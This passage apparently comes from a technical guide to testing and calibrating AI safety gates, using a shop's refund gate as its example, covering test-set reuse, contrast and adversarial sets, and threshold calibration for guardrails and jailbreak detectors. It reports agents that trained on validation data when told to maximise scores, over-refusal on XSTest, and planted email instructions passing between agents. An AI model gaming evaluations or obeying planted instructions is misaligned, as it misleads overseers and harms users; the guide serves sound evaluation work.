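*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such harm in about 60% of the searches it analysed.

These results are weaker evidence about a gate than they might seem. Fregonara and colleagues drew all 30 configurations at random, so no result influenced the next attempt. Relative to the variation between runs, the gain was largest on a language task with a much smaller pool of data. The shop also needs to know whether the miss rate is really 2% or 10%, while a leaderboard only has to put entries in the right order.

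### Small safety sets and automated search

ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculated that if 257,397 models fixed in advance were tested on it, there would be a 95% probability that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the true value, even without allowing for similarity between the models. The shop's 1,000 refunds are too few to measure even one gate's accuracy that precisely.

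The margin on the miss rate is wider because the miss rate depends only on the improper refunds. If the held-out set contains 100 of them, the guaranteed margin is 13.6 points for one use and almost 30 after 20 pass-or-fail answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that a test set is harder to overfit when there are many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000, so it has a protection that a gate that only allows or blocks lacks. The similarity between successive drafts of one policy should still help limit overfitting.

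Automated search raises the number of attempts. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes an AI research agent, claims that using one validation set both to guide a search and to pick the winner "inevitably leads to overfitting" as the search gets longer. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested agents and found little overfitting. They had agents built on Claude Opus improve models on eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred attempts. The agents saw only a validation score for each attempt, not the validation cases. On all eight datasets, the results on untouched data closely followed the validation results.

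They then replaced the score with a single bit indicating whether the agent had beaten its previous best. The agents did as well or slightly better on untouched data. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation cases, the guaranteed margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 1,000 cases, the margin at the seventh would be 10.5 points.

Bertran and colleagues' explanation is that good strategies are short. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) had proposed estimating overfitting from how much you would have to tell an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set for them to reproduce the model. Bertran and colleagues applied this idea to agents. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and it matched the original result to within 5% at 38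 of 41 checkpoints. A description that short can't contain many peculiarities of the validation cases.

When the agents could read the validation cases and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs, some trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. The researchers designed this as a stress test, and for several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added label errors. A fresh agent given a 128-token description could not reproduce any of the 38 inflated results, and it also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

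A team could apply that check by having someone rebuild the gate from a short description and the tuning set. A policy that depends on rules such as the one about headphones ordered on a Sunday would probably lose its advantage when rebuilt this way.

An agent that sees only scores on several thousand cases may do little to make a held-out set less reliable, but Mitra and Mahmud's results on the hearsay task suggest that this finding shouldn't be extended to sets of a few dozen cases.

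*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Agents that share what they learn should therefore count as one participant, with their tests added together.

### Keeping a test set usable

The surest way to stop engineers and agents from reading held-out cases is to give the set to someone else. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that scientific journals keep such data private and test each submitted finding against it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has a private attack set, discussed in a later section. Scores can still leak information about the cases, though, and the gate's developers can still read the cases if the outside party sends them through a service whose logs the developers can see. It is better for the outside party to run its own copy of the gate.

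The evaluation software can also leak answers. In the first study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which used recordings of Quran recitation, the failure report showed coding agents the expected answers. For the second study, the experimenters removed those answers from the report, told the agents to optimise only on the training cases, and scored each final solution on the test cases.

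Reporting only pass or fail has little downside when the question is whether to release a gate. But if the gate fails, the engineers don't learn whether it missed too much or blocked too much. They can look for the cause in the tuning set or in a separate diagnostic set. If they also want to publish a miss rate, Nakkiran and Błasiok propose keeping another small set and using it only after the gate has passed.

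A limit on submissions is easy to enforce and makes people think before each test. Kaggle limited how often participants could submit and also rounded their scores, but only to five decimal places, which is far too fine to hide anything on a few thousand cases. In the table above, a limit of 20 tests with exact scores still has a guaranteed margin of 27 points, so a limit works best together with coarse answers.

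Replacing the held-out set on a schedule removes the dependence that builds up between the gate and the set through reuse. The new cases also reflect current customers and scams. However, each replacement requires new labels, and scores from the old and new sets are not directly comparable because the new set may be harder. The team can run the previous gate on the new set to separate the effect of changing the gate from the effect of changing the cases.

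Once engineers have read the errors, the set should move to the tuning pool. A pass or fail result reveals one bit of information. Just listing which 10 of 100 improper refunds the gate missed reveals about 44 bits, because there are about 17 trillion possible lists, and the text of those refunds reveals far more. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of benchmark rounds, so that each can become a validation set after its round.

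The whole set has to move, not just the errors. If the shop transfers only the ten missed refunds and keeps the other 90, the same gate will miss none of those 90, and similar later versions will look nearly as good.

A shop with 3,000 labelled refunds beyond its tuning set could divide them at random into three sets of 1,000. The engineers test new versions against the first set and see only a pass or fail result. When they need to understand a failure, they open that entire set, add it to the tuning set and start using the second. An outside party holds the third set and scores the system on it once, just before release.

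## How are adversarial test sets built, and what can they show?

A random sample of refunds contains few hard cases, even if nobody has tuned on it. The shop's 1,000 held-out refunds may include only ten improper ones, and perhaps none where the customer missed the deadline by a day or two. A gate that ignores dates could pass such a test. To find out whether the gate handles dates, someone has to write cases where the date decides the answer.

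### Pairs that differ in one fact

Suppose a customer bought headphones on 1 March and asks for a refund on 29 March, 28 days later. That is within the shop's 30-day limit, so the gate should allow the refund. A tester copies the case and changes only the request date, to 2 April, which is 32 days after purchase, so the gate should block it. In another pair, the copy could keep the original dates but add an earlier refund to the order record.

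*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines a contrast set around a test case x as a sample of correctly labeled cases x′ whose distance from x is below some small ε. Their labels usually differ from that of x. No good formula exists for the distance between two texts, so experts judge which edits are small.

Contrast sets expose shortcuts that a random sample misses. For example, if most of the shop's improper refunds come from new accounts, a gate that blocks all new accounts would do well on a random sample. But both cases in the headphones pair involve the same account, so the gate gives them the same answer and gets one wrong.

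Gardner and colleagues therefore measure contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every case right. For pairs with opposite labels, this is the same as Song and colleagues' pair score, and accuracy limits it:

2 × accuracy − 1 ≤ consistency ≤ accuracy

A gate with 90% accuracy on 100 pairs makes 20 errors in 200 cases. Consistency is 80% if those errors fall in 20 different pairs and 90% if they fall in ten.

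Models of the time did worse on the edited cases in all ten datasets tested. The language model BERT classified 93.8% of the original film reviews correctly, 84.2% of the edited ones, and both versions in 77.8% of pairs. Its error rates on the two versions add up to 22.0%, almost the same as the 22.2% of pairs in which it got at least one review wrong. So in nearly every failed pair BERT made only one error, giving both reviews the same verdict although the edit had reversed the correct one.

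Edited cases can also be harder for people. On the film reviews, people scored 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after, but on a reading task their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so part of the model's 15-point drop there may reflect harder questions. The shop could check its own pairs by having employees judge both versions. In most of the datasets, each case took one to three minutes to write.

### Changing the policy instead of the case

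If a gate reads its policy along with the case, a tester can edit the policy and keep the case the same. Feng and colleagues point out that a ban on attempting an operation and a ban on completing it can lead to different verdicts on the same failed tool call. If the agent tries to refund $1,200 and the payment service rejects the request, the agent has broken only the ban on attempting such refunds.

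In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took cases that broke a written policy and deleted only the rule or rules that each case broke, so that the right answer became "safe". In the shop example, the tester would delete the 30-day rule and submit the request made after 32 days. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply user-written policies, switched in only 36%.

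On an ordinary test, a guard gets the same score for correctly answering "unsafe" whether it found the broken rule or recognised content resembling harm it saw in training. Deleting the rule distinguishes the two cases. DynaGuard mostly still answered "unsafe" after the deletion, although the remaining rules no longer supported that verdict. Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that its specialised training weakened its ability to reason about policies. A guard like this could keep enforcing a shop's old return window after the shop had extended it.

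Another result in the same paper suggests that recognising familiar harm is not the whole explanation. When the researchers deleted the entire policy, all three models called almost everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. A guard that only recognised familiar harm would have kept flagging it. DynaGuard may instead apply a related rule too broadly, or treat the presence of any rules as a sign that something is wrong. Some of its "unsafe" answers could also be right, if a remaining rule covers the case and the original labels missed that.

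The exact percentages also call for caution. The paper proposes a competing guard and doesn't report how many cases this test used. Qwen3-4B had an F1 of only 26.9% with the full policy, so it often answered "safe" when the broken rule was still there. It is unclear whether the model's 64% includes such cases.

Li, Zhao and Xiao also shuffled the order of the rules, which should not change the results. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%. Another guard, GuardReasoner-3B, improved from 60.7% to 67.1%. Rule order alone can evidently move a guard's score by several points in either direction.

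### Tests for each rule

Shuffling the rules is an example of an invariance test, one of three kinds of test in CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software engineering. For the refund gate, they might look like this:

| Test | Refund cases | The gate fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Fifty plain requests, each made after the deadline and improper for no other reason | It allows any of them |
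| Invariance | The same request with another customer name, city or typing error | Its decision changes |
| Directional expectation | The same request with an earlier purchase date | Its risk score falls |

Invariance and directional tests compare the gate's answers with each other, so they need no reference labels and the shop can run them on thousands of unlabelled refunds. They can't replace labelled cases, though, because a gate that allows everything never changes its decision.

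In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues found that changing place names in tweets about airlines changed one commercial model's sentiment prediction in 20.8% of tests. In their user study, people using CheckList, their testing method, wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) tests large language models with similar edits.

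A moderation classifier is similar to a gate, and *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides 29 functional tests for classifiers that detect hate speech. The researchers listed 59 candidate tests, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and kept those with clear answers. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hateful statement, and eleven cover harmless statements that resemble them. Five people labelled each of 3,901 cases. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and every other case from the same template, which left 3,728.

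The separate scores showed errors that were not visible in the average. In a December 2020 test, Google Jigsaw's Perspective was right on 76.6% of all cases. It caught every direct threat but correctly passed only 3.8% of statements such as "No Muslim deserves to die" and 15.6% of those that quoted hate to condemn it. Several interviewees had complained about this last type of error. The shop's complaints staff could probably name the gate's typical mistakes too.

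*SafePyramid* (2026) tests guard models on one policy rule at a time. Some of its rules are distractors, which relate to the conversation's topic but do not apply to what happened in it. To test a rule against refunding gift cards, the shop could write a case where the customer mentions a gift card but is returning a kettle. A gate that reacts to the words "gift card" would wrongly block the kettle refund.

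### Harmless cases that look harmful

A customer who writes "Please ignore my previous message, I gave the wrong order number" sounds a little like someone trying to slip the agent a command. Another might use a violent word, writing that a blender "murdered" a smoothie. If both returns are valid, the gate should allow them. To catch a gate that allows everything, the tester pairs each message with a second case that has the same wording but an order the shop has already refunded, which the gate should refuse.

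*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of this kind, has 250 safe questions of ten types, such as asking how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones made by small edits, such as replacing the process with a person. The models it first tested are now outdated, but their results show why both sets of questions matter. Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions, including 24 of the 25 that placed violent words in a safe context such as a video game. Mistral 7B would have looked like the best model on the safe questions alone, because it fully refused only two of them, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

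XSTest is still in use. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for safety tests, includes all 450 of its questions, and *PL-Guard* (2026) evaluates a new guard on them. But the questions have been public since 2023, and developers also train on them. Li, Zhao and Xiao put all 450 into their guard's training data, so XSTest would be testing that guard on questions it was trained on.

Policies can also be written to fit the test. The policy that *PL-Guard* uses for XSTest tells the guard to treat figurative phrases as benign and to allow questions about definitions, which are two of XSTest's ten types. A good result shows that the guard can follow those instructions, but it is weaker evidence about harmless cases that the policy doesn't mention. A shop that wants to measure over-blocking should write new harmless cases based on its own complaints.

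### Crossing several difficulties

Real requests can be difficult in more than one way at once. A customer may describe an item without giving an order number, so that two orders match, and one of them may lack a purchase date. If each problem independently affects 5% of refund requests, both occur together in 0.25% of them, which is about two or three cases in a held-out set of 1,000.

A tester can instead write the same number of cases for every combination of difficulties. Ribeiro and colleagues' software does this automatically by filling a template with every combination of words from several lists. For the shop, three yes-or-no difficulties (an unclear order, a missing date and a payment split between two cards) give eight combinations. With 25 improper refunds for each, the set has 200 cases. AmPermBench, described in its own section below, combines several kinds of ambiguity in this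 way.

The gate might miss 4% of improper refunds when only the order is unclear or only the date is missing, but 40% when both problems occur together. A test that introduced one difficulty at a time would not find this. However, six yes-or-no difficulties give 64 combinations, or 1,600 cases at 25 each, so the team has to choose which difficulties to combine. The overall miss rate also weights every combination equally, however rare it is in the shop's traffic.

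### Writing cases until the gate fails

All these methods depend on someone guessing where the gate is weak. Another approach uses the gate's answers to guide the search. An employee gets a test copy of the gate and tries to write an improper refund request that it allows. The employee sees each decision immediately and revises the request until the gate allows it. A colleague who can't see the decision then checks that the refund really is improper.

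*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers built Adversarial NLI, a 2020 dataset about whether one statement follows from another. Paid writers tried to fool BERT in the first of three rounds and a stronger model, RoBERTa, in the other two. Before each later round, the developers trained the model on the cases from earlier rounds. Dynabench, a 2021 platform, made this process continuous.

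Unlike a fixed list of rules to check, this method can find weaknesses that nobody predicted. But it keeps cases because one particular model failed on them, so scores on the finished set are hard to interpret.

### Why a set of failures is unfair

Suppose employees write 1,000 improper requests without seeing any gate's answers. Gates A, B and C each miss 100 of them. A and B are unrelated and make their errors independently, while C uses the same underlying model as A and shares 60 of its misses. The team then keeps only the 100 requests that A missed:

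| Gate | Miss rate on all 1,000 requests | Miss rate on A's 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100% |
| C, a relative of A | 10% | 60% |
| B, unrelated to A | 10% | 10% |

The last column reflects how much each gate's errors overlap with A's. If the team had kept B's failures instead, B would have come last. Neither column estimates a miss rate on ordinary traffic, because employees wrote all 1,000 requests for the test.

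Phang and colleagues measured how the choice of filtering model affects test results, using four existing datasets. They trained many simple classifiers on one language model's internal representation of the cases, removed the cases that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. They did this with each of 18 models. On one task where most models had scored 80% to 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of models also changed with the choice of filter. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, on data filtered with its own representations.

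The surviving cases also had less reliable labels. In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each case, and they had disagreed more about the cases that survived stronger filtering models. If the shop keeps only the refunds that a good gate gets wrong, it will also collect refunds that its employees disagree about or have mislabelled.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a new model can top the ranking on a test set built from another model's failures either by making fewer errors than that model or merely by making different ones, because the set leaves out the cases that would reveal the new errors. Selection can also remove every case that tests a skill the old model had. For example, if gate A catches every repeated refund, a set of its failures contains none, and a new gate that allows all of them would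 not score any lower. Bowman and Dahl prefer larger ordinary benchmarks with better labels.

Dynabench's developers had addressed part of this criticism in advance, arguing that ordinary benchmarks "saturate" and contain accidental patterns that models exploit, a complaint Bowman and Dahl quote. Phang and colleagues also partly defend the method. Their filtered sets were harder for nearly all models, not just the one used for filtering, and rankings naturally become unstable when every model scores close to chance. They suggest filtering with several different models. For disputed cases, they propose comparing a model's answers with the full range of human judgements instead of a single label.

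The criticism is strongest when a team uses a set of failures to rank gates. A team that wants to repair gate A has good reason to collect A's failures. To compare gates, it should keep every valid request the employees wrote, including those A blocked, and the employees should write them without seeing any gate's answers. Gardner and colleagues follow this rule for contrast sets, although they allow a quick look at a model's answers at the start to decide which kinds of edit are worth the effort.

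Bowman and Dahl suggest another fair comparison, a competition to see how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. The shop could give the same employees two hours with each vendor's gate to write cases against it, then count the improper refunds they get through.

### An opponent who adapts

Unlike the fixed sets in this section, that competition uses employees who respond to the gate they are testing. A fixed set stays the same whichever gate the team tests. Even Adversarial NLI is a fixed set for any model released after it, because its writers never saw that model's answers. An adaptive opponent sees the result of each attempt and changes the next one, as a dishonest customer can. Researchers who tested published defences against adaptive opponents have found that many of the defences were much weaker than they had appeared on fixed sets.

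The result of an adaptive test depends on the opponent's skill, knowledge and time. If two employees find no way through in eight hours, that is useful evidence, but a professional fraudster might find one in an hour. The test report should therefore state who tried, for how long, and what they could see of the gate's scores and policy. Adaptive tests are also hard to repeat exactly, so it helps to keep a fixed set for comparing versions from week to week. Testers can add their successful attacks to that set and note which version of the gate each one got past.

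### Claims an adversarial set supports

A single failure proves that a weakness exists, as long as someone has checked that the test case is labeled correctly. If the gate's answers vary from run to run, the team should submit the case several times. A gate that allows an improper refund in three runs out of ten still has a weakness, because a customer can ask again.

An adversarial set can also show that a repair works on the kind of case it was meant for, but only if the engineers haven't read the test cases. If the shop has 40 deadline pairs, the engineers could study 20 while rewriting the policy and test on the other 20. The proper case in each pair would reveal a repair that blocks everything near the deadline. The team also needs to test ordinary refunds to find out whether the new wording causes false alarms elsewhere.

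A third legitimate claim is that one version beats another on the set. This comparison is fair if neither version's errors influenced the choice of cases. Suppose a gate's answers vary at random, and it has a 10% chance of missing an improper refund each time it checks one. If the team collects 100 of its misses and resubmits them, the same gate will miss only about 10. A new version that is no better would show the same apparent drop in miss rate, from 100% to 10%. The team can detect this error by rerunning the old version alongside the new one.

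A model's average score on a test set depends on the mix of cases the builders chose. Perspective was right on 89.5% of the hateful cases in *HateCheck* and 48.2% of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 76.6% because 69% of the cases were hateful. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless cases, it would have been 68.9%.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a fault but can't confirm that there is none. For example, a gate that handles all 40 deadline pairs correctly may still fail when the customer bought the headphones in another time zone.

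## Does a threshold set on one group of cases hold on another?

A threshold that blocks 5% of proper refunds in one month may block 9% two months later, even if nobody has changed the gate.

### Setting a threshold by rank

Suppose the shop will accept a false-alarm rate of 5%. It takes 200 proper refunds that played no part in tuning, runs the gate on them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score with rank

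(1 − a)(n + 1), rounded up

where a is the target rate and n is the number of calibration cases. Here that is 0.95 × 201 = 190.95, so the shop uses the 191st score, and nine of the 200 refunds score above it.

A new proper refund from the same source is equally likely to score in any of the 201 possible places among those scores. The gate blocks it only if its score lands in one of the top ten places, so the chance of a block is 10/201, or just under 5%.

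This argument works for any gate, good or bad, and for any distribution of scores. It requires only that the new case be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 201 scores is equally likely. Random draws from the same month's proper refunds meet this condition.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the shop might have drawn. The shop has only one set, and its threshold may have a true false-alarm rate above or below 5%. Across possible sets of 200, that rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 191. Its mean is 5.0%, its standard deviation is 1.5 points, and it lies between about 2.7% and 7.7% for 90% of sets.

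Lower targets require more cases. With 200 refunds and a target of 1%, the threshold is the second-highest score, and the true rate has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. At that target, with fewer than 99 refunds, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of refunds, so no score in the set is high enough to serve as the threshold.

*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (Samaraweera and Shekhar, 2026) reports this variation for a watermark detector, which looks for a statistical pattern that a developer plants in a model's choice of words to make its text recognisable later. The researchers set a threshold on 200 unwatermarked responses, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate, then measured the actual rate on 800 others. Over 20 random splits of the same 1,000 responses, the rate averaged 4.84%,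 with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points and a range of 2.4% to 8.6%.

The theory predicts a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for this design, including the error from measuring on only 800 responses. The paper calls the variation "drift", but both parts of each split came from the same pool, so chance is enough to explain it. The detector caught 78% of watermarked responses on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Samaraweera and Shekhar recommend publishing this spread with the detection results, since a single lucky split could make the detector look much better than it is.

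### When the new cases are different

Exchangeability can fail when the mix of cases changes, even if no new kind of case appears. Suppose the gate blocks 23% of proper refunds on gift orders, where the name on the request differs from the buyer's, and 3% of all other proper refunds. In November, gifts make up 10% of proper refunds, so the overall false-alarm rate is 5%. In January they make up 30%, and the overall rate rises to 9%, although the gate still blocks the same share of each kind.

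Changing how requests are written can have a larger effect. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public guardrail for AI agents that handle email. DonkeyRail scores how closely an agent's reply matches the emails the agent has retrieved, because a reply that repeats a planted instruction can pass it on to the next agent. Some harmless replies also match closely, for example when a user asks the agent to quote an email.

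Xiao's rule for setting the threshold allowed at most three alerts among 192 harmless calibration replies. The resulting threshold flagged none, which under this rule means that at least the four highest scores were tied. He then applied the threshold to harmless replies to requests written from new templates, with source emails in new formats. It flagged 15 of 192 replies by GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 by GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%).

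If the new replies were exchangeable with the old ones, a threshold that raised no alerts in 192 old cases would have a true alert rate below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. This calculation assumes the replies are independent, but each set contained eight replies to each of only 24 request templates. If replies to the same template always scored alike, the limit would be about 12%. Chance could then explain Luna's 7.8%, but it could hardly explain Sol's 35.9%.

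The templates and the source formats changed together, so Xiao does not attribute the failure to either one. In an earlier experiment where calibration and test replies shared templates, the calibrated threshold produced no false alerts on the test replies. Raising the threshold also made the guardrail miss more of the 19 Luna replies that led later agents to follow the planted instruction. It caught 11 of them at the default setting and one at the calibrated setting.

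### From curated prompts to real users

*Beyond AUROC* examines the common practice of setting the threshold on a tidy public dataset of harmless prompts. It covers five jailbreak detectors, each on four language models. Four of the detectors use the model's internal signals, and a simpler one measures how unusual the text is. The researchers set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then measured the rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains requests by real users.

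For a detector called MTK, the rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts but ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% on ToxicChat, depending on the language model. Chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. On WildChat, another collection of real requests, the rate was above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

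The threshold set on Dolly was too low because Dolly prompts got lower scores than real requests. The small number of calibration prompts was not the cause, since MTK's false-alarm rate was lower when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat. For MTK and for a linear probe on the model's activations, Dolly prompts may have scored lower partly because other Dolly prompts were among the harmless examples used to build the detector. A calibration set from the same source as the tuning set can therefore give too low a threshold even when the two share no cases.

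The table shows how the linear probe performed when the researchers moved its threshold. The last two columns are averages over twelve attack families.

| Language model | False alarms on ToxicChat, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught, threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
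| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the false-alarm rate down to roughly the stated 5% target or below, but the probe then caught far fewer attacks. Its higher detection rates had depended on a false-alarm rate two to four times the target.

### How a gate can fail while its AUC stays the same

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the order and the AUC don't change, but more cases end up above a fixed threshold.

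For example, let the scores of proper refunds follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of improper refunds the same curve with mean 3. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. The shop then replaces the model that produces the scores and keeps the threshold:

| Change in all scores | False-alarm rate | Improper refunds caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
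| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found changes of this kind in real model updates. They trained linear probes on the activations of open-weight language models to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced each model with an updated version and kept the probe and threshold unchanged. Their main results cover 16 updates, two of them tested on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons.

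False alarms rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version, yet the AUC fell by only 0.0058. A later update of the instruction-following model, from version 0.1 to 0.2, instead cut the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973. Someone watching only the AUC would have missed both problems and could not have told whether the gate was raising more false alarms or missing more harmful prompts.

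Shire and Kim count a threshold as damaged if the false-alarm rate at least doubles or falls to half or less. The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons that started from base models. In the other nine, which mostly covered updates to models already trained to follow instructions, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one.

This difference doesn't establish that later updates are safer. The base-model comparisons used raw prompt text, while the others mostly used each model's chat format, and the researchers had no fixed rule for choosing the base-model updates. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters. The results show that a threshold can fail badly after an ordinary update, but not how often that happens to commercial gates.

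A uniform shift in the harmless prompts' scores explains only some of the changes in the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim also calculated what the rate would be if the update had changed only the mean and spread of those scores. Across 63 measurements on the mostly instruction-following models, this estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 90% of cases, compared with 73% when only the mean could change. Among the 22 measurements where the rate had clearly moved, the figures were 77% and 41%.

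A gate can also fail despite a high AUC when nothing has changed. If every attack in one family scores higher than 94% of acceptable cases but lower than the other 6%, the AUC for that family is 0.94, yet a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate catches none of the attacks. *Beyond AUROC* reports a very similar case. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for one family of attacks and caught 11.4% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, but all of them at 7.6%. When scores are bunched this tightly near the threshold, chance variation in calibration can determine whether the gate stops a whole family of attacks.

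Some gates produce scores that leave hardly any choice of threshold. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. If 3% of acceptable cases score exactly 1, the team can block all cases with that score and accept a 3% false-alarm rate, or block none of them. It has no setting that gives 1%. (Na's paper proposes a rival guard with more evenly spread scores.)

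### Learn then Test

With the ranked-score rule and 200 calibration cases, the threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 5% about 45% of the time. A shop that has promised its customers a limit may want more certainty. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. For the refund gate, the method works like this:

1. Choose a limit on the false-alarm rate, here 5%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, also 5%.
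2. List the possible thresholds from highest to lowest without looking at the calibration scores.
3. Start with the highest threshold and count its false alarms among the 200 proper refunds. Calculate the chance of seeing that few or fewer if the true rate were 5%. This chance is the p-value.
4. If the p-value is at most 5%, accept the threshold and test the next one down. Stop at the first threshold that fails.
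5. Use any accepted threshold, normally the lowest because it catches the most improper refunds.

Four false alarms in 200 give a p-value of 2.6%, and five give 6.2%, so the lowest accepted threshold can have at most four. The ranked-score rule allowed nine. This stricter rule gives the shop at least 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within the limit, but it also raises the threshold, which lets more improper refunds through.

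Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance of a mistake, which here means accepting a threshold whose true rate is above 5%. The fixed order prevents that increase because the method must accept the earliest such threshold on the list before it can accept any later one, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Without a fixed order, the shop could use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each would need a p-value of at most 0.25%, which allows only two false alarms in 200.

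These p-values use the binomial distribution, which suits decisions that are simply right or wrong. For losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality:

p = exp[−2n(limit − observed average)²]

Hoeffding's formula, which applies when the observed average is below the limit, is simple but strict. With 200 cases and a limit of 5%, even zero false alarms give a p-value of 0.37. With 1,000 cases, the highest observed rate that passes is 1.1% under Hoeffding's formula and 3.8% under the binomial calculation. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a combined bound that is tighter than Hoeffding's alone.

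Learn then Test can also handle several requirements at once, such as at most 5% false alarms and at most 10% misses. It also works for a gate with two thresholds, one for blocking a case and one for sending it to a person. If no setting passes, the method returns none, and the team has no guarantee.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the ranked-score rule to losses of different sizes. Like that rule, it limits an average over calibration sets and new cases, not the rate of one particular threshold. Suppose the shop wants to lose no more than $20 per improper refund on average, and no single loss can exceed $1,000:

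1. Collect 200 improper refunds and run the gate on them.
2. For each possible threshold, add up the value of the refunds that the gate would allow.
3. Add $1,000 for the next case, as if it were the worst possible one, and divide by 201.
4. Use the highest threshold for which the result, at this threshold and all lower ones, is at most $20.

The losses on the 200 refunds can then total at most $3,020, an average of $15.10 each. The gap between $15.10 and $20 allows for the case the shop hasn't seen. The guarantee requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss, which is true here because a lower threshold can only block more refunds. Learn then Test doesn't have this requirement.

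If the loss is 1 for each false alarm and 0 otherwise, the method uses proper refunds and looks for the lowest acceptable threshold. It allows nine false alarms in 200, the same number as the ranked-score rule.

### What the guarantees cover when cases change

Neither Learn then Test nor conformal risk control guarantees that a threshold set on one group of cases will hold on a different group. Learn then Test assumes that the calibration cases and the new ones are drawn independently from the same source, and conformal risk control assumes that they are exchangeable. Shire and Kim point out that scores from before a model update may not meet these conditions, but fresh scores from the updated model could if the prompts still represent the gate's traffic.

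A team that can put an upper limit on the change can calculate a worst-case false-alarm rate. If at least 90% of new proper refunds still resemble the calibration set, the average false-alarm rate under the ranked-score rule cannot exceed 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. This assumes the gate blocks every unfamiliar refund, so the true rate will usually be lower.

A rise in fraud alone doesn't affect a false-alarm guarantee, because the shop set the threshold using only proper refunds. It would affect a gate that always blocks the top-scoring 1% of all traffic. As fraud increases, improper refunds fill more of the top 1%, so the threshold rises and the gate misses cases it used to catch.

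Shire and Kim measured a similar effect when they used mixed traffic to transfer a threshold across an update. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of the traffic, false alarms fell to between 12% and 31% of the target, and the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

### When to recalibrate

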